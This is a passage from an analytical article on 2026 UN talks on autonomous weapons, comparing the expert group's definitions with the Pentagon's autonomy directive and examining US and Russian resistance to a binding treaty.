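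An explanation that the chair read into the record is even closer to the Pentagon's definitions. Delegates had asked about the words "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair answered that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system makes its own choice. The 2023 reissue of the directive defines a "specific target group" in almost the same way and also gives a formation as an example. American diplomats knew that definition and may well have suggested it, but the transcript does not show who did.

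The group differed from the directive on another point. The chair recorded that delegates had considered but not adopted proposals based on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon's users intend, so a drone that can choose targets but normally waits for its operator could be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under paragraph 25.

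Aurel Sari, the international lawyer who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, also argues that because paragraph 25 covers components that merely operate together, it could include sensors and software spread across a network, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. The directive does not normally cover such combinations.

It is less clear what happened to the draft's language on human judgment. A few hours before the group adopted the report, the Turkish delegate said that its references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Both ideas were therefore still in the draft that evening. But according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation, the United States and Russia spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the draft behind closed doors. They removed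 requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that states take ethics into account, and that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

The *Post* also noted that several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary. This is true of some of them. Both versions of the directive require tests of whether a weapon works as expected, and the 2023 reissue includes ethical principles for AI. But another deleted provision would have required a person to review every target, which neither version of the directive requires.

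The State Department did not answer the newspaper's questions, so we can only guess at its reasons. American officials may accept a rule in an order they can rewrite but not in a text that other states could later turn into law. President Trump had also ordered a revision of the directive in June, and the delegation may not have wanted to endorse rules the Pentagon was about to drop. Either way, the US government did not automatically support the directive's rules on reliability, even though it had written them.

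### Did a national policy help to prevent a treaty?

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report good enough to start treaty negotiations. The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start them. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

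The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide only afterward whether it is binding. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted it.

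Critics of the directive suspect that it made this kind of resistance easier. A government with a published policy can say that it already takes the problem seriously and that others should do the same, which makes a treaty look unnecessary. Mark Gubrud predicted in 2012 that the Pentagon would use the directive to deflect questions. In 2023, the International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argued that the reissued directive could help the development of these weapons instead of controlling it. It also noted that the United States and nine other countries investing in them had resisted a treaty since 2014.

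The United States replies that the law of war already applies to these weapons, and that states would do more good by working out how to follow it. It has also objected to international regulation of military AI more broadly. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on the subject that set up a meeting of states, saying that this risked "the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

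The first part of this reply is reasonable. A detailed rule on testing may protect more civilians than a broad phrase about human control that every army interprets differently, and the directive shows what such rules can look like. But the deletions of September 2026 weaken the argument. A delegation that had asked for specific measures instead of broad standards reportedly helped delete one of the most practical measures, the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable.

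Even so, the directive can only have been a small part of the reason there is no treaty. Britain opposed a moratorium in 2013 although it had no comparable procedure. Under the consensus rule, Russia's refusal alone would have stopped negotiations in November 2026, whatever the United States did. The directive gave American diplomats a respectable alternative to a treaty, but their government's opposition to binding rules did not depend on it.

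States that want a treaty could still write one elsewhere, as they did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States joined neither agreement. If it also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its forces would remain under the existing law of war and the version of the directive then in force.
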